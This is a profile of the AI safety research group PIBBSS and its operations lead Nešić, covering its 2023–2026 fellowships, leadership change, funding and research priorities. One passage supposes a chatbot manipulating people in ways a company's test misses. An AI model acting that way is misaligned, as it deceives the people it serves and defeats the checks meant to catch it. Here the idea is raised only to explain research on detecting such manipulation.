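*Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship 2023*, which Nora Ammann and Nešić published in February 2024, gives the clearest picture of his early work. They ran the program, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows worked from home for the first half and then spent six weeks together in Prague at Fixed Point, a shared office that later closed. PIBBSS gave them desks and housing in Prague and held two retreats of four or five days. The organizing took about one and a half full-time jobs, split between Ammann and Nešić, plus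 some outside help with applications and reading groups.

Since 2022, they had added the six weeks in person and three written reports in which fellows set out their goals and progress and imagined how the project might fail. The program now ended with a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. A few fellows worked without a mentor, which the organizers allowed if they were excited about the project and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. Ammann and Nešić thought this had gone well and could ease the field's shortage of mentors.

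They were considerably more excited about the research than they had been the year before, and partly credited the reports. But the new fellows also averaged about three more years of research experience, so they might have done better work anyway.

The projects varied widely. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, tested whether groups of language models can do things that a single model cannot. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how courts could make AI companies pay for the risks they create. He wanted companies to be liable for harm even if they had been careful, and to pay punitive damages as well. The extra damages matter because a company has little financial reason to guard against a disaster too large for it to pay for. One fellow submitted no written work.

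PIBBSS often quotes the researcher Abram Demski's praise for Martín Soto, a fellow who worked on decision theory. Demski gave a 20 percent chance that Soto "will clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die".

Several fellows stayed in the field, and some joined AI safety organizations or became PIBBSS affiliates. Ammann and Nešić believed that the program had caused more of these moves than in 2022. They don't explain how they judged this, and people who spend a summer on AI safety are already more likely than most to work on it later. The fellows' own accounts are more specific. One counted about ten actual or potential collaborators gained through PIBBSS and about 30 people they would now feel comfortable asking about research.

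Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems and has published more than 125 papers, had not known how to start in AI safety until he attended a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. He then became an affiliate. His experience is probably the best argument for operations work at PIBBSS, because a well-run event with the right people drew him in.

### The change of leadership in 2024

In July 2024, Nora Ammann announced that she was leaving to work for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. She became a technical specialist in its Safeguarded AI program, under David "davidad" Dalrymple. PIBBSS says her time as director ended that spring, so the handover had probably begun before she announced it.

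Two people took over her role. Nešić, who had been at the organization longer, stayed in charge of all operations. Lucas Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months earlier, took charge of research. Teixeira has a background in philosophy, anthropology and computer science, and had worked at the AI safety company Conjecture.

PIBBSS also set up a board, with Ammann as president. The other members were Tan Zhi Xuan, a PhD student at MIT; Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of the research group Timaeus; Ben Goldhaber, who directs the shared office FAR Labs; and Weil, the law professor from the 2023 fellowship. Most of them knew PIBBSS well, so they could give better advice than strangers but were less independent of the people they oversaw. Xuan had been involved from the start, and Gietelink Oldenziel advised PIBBSS on which academics to recruit.

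Ammann called Nešić and Teixeira the "Executive Team". Nešić signed one EA Forum comment as "ED of Operations", presumably short for executive director. Ryan Kidd, a leader of MATS, called Nešić the Operations Director and Teixeira the Research Director. Ammann, Nešić and Kidd did not use "co-director", although it would be a fair description of the arrangement.

Kidd wrote that he respected Nešić a lot and did not yet know Teixeira well. He gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, the minimum it had asked for, mainly to keep the request open while other donors considered it.

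### The 2024 and 2025 fellowships

The third fellowship was under way when the leadership changed. It had 12 fellows, a third fewer than in 2023, and they spent all three months at LISA, a shared AI safety office in London. PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel to direct the program, so Nešić no longer had to run it with one colleague.

According to PrincInt's review of the program, the organizers cut the closing retreat because money was short, then found that a proper ending mattered more than they had expected. Fellows liked having meals provided and being around people working hard on similar problems. The organizers concluded that they needed to do more to bring the group together, provide more technical help with experiments, and support people after the program ended.

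Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. One called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally), which is good for a newcomer to the field but not a breakthrough. The public review omits the number of applicants and the cost of the program, and PIBBSS offered the full version only to funders. Kidd had encouraged PIBBSS to publish how it selects applicants and research topics so that others could suggest improvements.

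The fellows presented their work at an online symposium from 10 to 13 September 2024. PIBBSS announced 13 half-hour talks, one from each of the 12 fellows and one from a member of the 2023 group. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, spoke about sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler "features". He found that some features appear together far more often than they would by chance, so researchers who study features one at a time could miss patterns that only show up in combination. Another speaker, the journalist Shaun Raviv, had used the fellowship to learn enough about AI safety to write about it for a wider audience.

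For 2025, PIBBSS added places for up to six fellows to study cooperation among AI systems, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation. It offered $3,000 a month, plus $1,000 for housing if a fellow had to move. It also promised $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant, which was cheap compared with the cost of a fellow and could reach people who would never see an advertisement on an AI safety forum. When PIBBSS announced the places, less than six months before the start, it had not decided whether to hold the program in Berkeley or London.

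### Six months of funds

In the comment he signed as "ED of Operations", Nešić wrote that PIBBSS had about six months of funding left. The comment's position in his list suggests he wrote it between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2025. He estimated from the previous year's costs that an extra fellow cost about $20,000 for three months. At the 2025 rates, up to $12,000 of that would have gone to the fellow for living costs. The Manifund request gives $30,000 per fellow, but states that its figures are approximate and may be too high.

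Nešić thought PIBBSS could use about $3 million over the next 18 months. The Manifund request sets out that plan, along with a smaller and a larger one:

| Plan | Total | Operations | Technical staff | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare bones | $1.2 million | 12 months | 4 | 10 |
| Main | $3 million | 18 months | 7 | 20 |
| Upper | $5.1 million | 24 months | 8 | 20 a year for two years |

The main plan cost $1.8 million more than the smallest one, but the ten extra fellows accounted for only $200,000 to $300,000 of the difference. Most of the rest was for more researchers on staff and another six months of work. PIBBSS also let donors fund individual places, which was a much cheaper way to add fellows. But Nešić said that extra places depended on first covering the fixed costs of the staff who ran the program.

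The shortage seems to have affected the affiliates too. PIBBSS had six affiliates in 2024. In its early 2025 call for fellowship applicants, it mentioned only three technical researchers on six-month terms and said it was looking for money to support longer terms.

Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, provided relief. It had recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* quotes it as recommending three more grants in May 2025, worth $1,686,290 in total. This is about seven times the earlier amount and falls between the bare-bones and main plans. It would pay for 56 to 84 extra fellows at $20,000 to $30,000 each, so it probably also covers staff or more than one year. The grants came about four months after applications for the 2025 program closed, so PIBBSS had started recruiting before its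 largest known grant was public.

Money seems to have remained a worry. In a later comment on Manifund, the researcher Gavin Leech wrote that, as far as he knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year of funds, which he thought ill-suited to research that might take many years to produce results. He also wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety had quite often come through PIBBSS. He disclosed that he had volunteered on its admissions team.

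### A new name and an old job title

By December 2025, PIBBSS had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but it kept the old name for the fellowship. The new name drops the reference to "biological and social systems", which suits an organization that now recruits many mathematicians. That month, PrincInt advertised two-year research posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto, along with the 2026 fellowship in London.

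It was also hiring an events and operations specialist at $80,000 to $100,000 a year. The specialist would work remotely from the United States or Canada and travel to events there and in Europe. Nešić posted all three openings on the EA Forum.

The operations work has kept growing since then. In mid-2026, PIBBSS announced its first winter fellowship, which would bring about 20 researchers to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows would get $3,000 a month, a return flight, housing and meals on workdays. At the time of the announcement, PIBBSS counted more than 73 former fellows, up from about 50 at the start of 2025.

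Nešić's current title is less certain. In June 2026 his EA Forum profile still listed him as Director of Operations at PIBBSS, but it used the organization's old name, so he may not have updated it recently. No staff page or announcement from 2026 has turned up to confirm the title, but there is no sign that he has left.

### Philosophy in a hurry

Teixeira took charge of research at PIBBSS, so Nešić's comments on research priorities are best read as his own opinions. In one comment, he reported that a PIBBSS mentor had told him AI safety needed more philosophers working on foundational questions, rather than more "prosaic" researchers, who try to make current kinds of AI models safer. Nešić agreed, writing that even if advanced AI comes soon, "we need to figure out some philosophy FAST".

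He gave no examples, but a project from the 2023 fellowship shows what he might have had in mind. Erin Cooper set out to distinguish manipulative communication by an AI system from communication in good faith. A company needs this distinction to test whether its chatbot manipulates people. If the company gets the distinction wrong, it may train the chatbot to avoid honest persuasion, or to manipulate people in ways the test misses.

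PIBBSS takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with theorists that safety will require new concepts, but thinks experiments on today's models should guide the search for them. In prosaic work, it considers tests of a model's behavior insufficient unless researchers also look inside the model, and it thinks those who do look inside don't try hard enough to prove themselves wrong. It expects AI companies to put plenty of effort into training models to behave well, but worries that they will pursue better benchmark scores instead of understanding.

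Kidd had argued for more applied work when he funded PIBBSS in 2024. About half of the technical research that MATS supported was applied, such as work on overseeing and controlling AI systems, and he thought this mix was a better overall strategy. He thought some of the basic research at PIBBSS was unlikely to prove useful, and that it would matter most if AI became dangerous very suddenly or if people failed to build early AI systems that could do much of the remaining safety research.

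Short timelines make Nešić's position harder to defend than he suggests. PIBBSS expected superintelligent AI in roughly 3 to 15 years. Philosophers have argued about some of the relevant questions for centuries, and needing an answer soon does not make one likely. Work on current models can at least show within months whether an idea helps. His view is more convincing for narrow questions like Cooper's, where even a rough answer could improve an upcoming test.

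But Kidd did not want PIBBSS to become more like MATS. He feared that it was moving toward mainstream interpretability and urged it to "embrace the weird", because few other organizations would support unusual ideas. He had some reason to worry, since PIBBSS's review of its 2024 fellowship described more work on present-day AI systems than the year before and a plan to better balance technical and theoretical projects. Recruiting more philosophers would be one way to restore that balance, so Kidd and Nešić want much the same thing from PIBBSS, though they may disagree about the field as a whole.

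Nešić also wants organizations to work on gradual disempowerment, the risk that people will slowly lose influence over their economies and governments as AI takes over work that once required them. For example, a government that depends on workers for its taxes has a strong reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, even if nobody had set out to take power.

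He called work on this problem "definitely impactful" and probably at least somewhat tractable, but admitted he was unsure what it would look like. Such confidence is hard to justify for work that nobody has yet described, though the problem may well be important. His own studies point to one possible approach. According to the Manifund request, he was working toward a finance PhD on how to design financial institutions for a world with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy.
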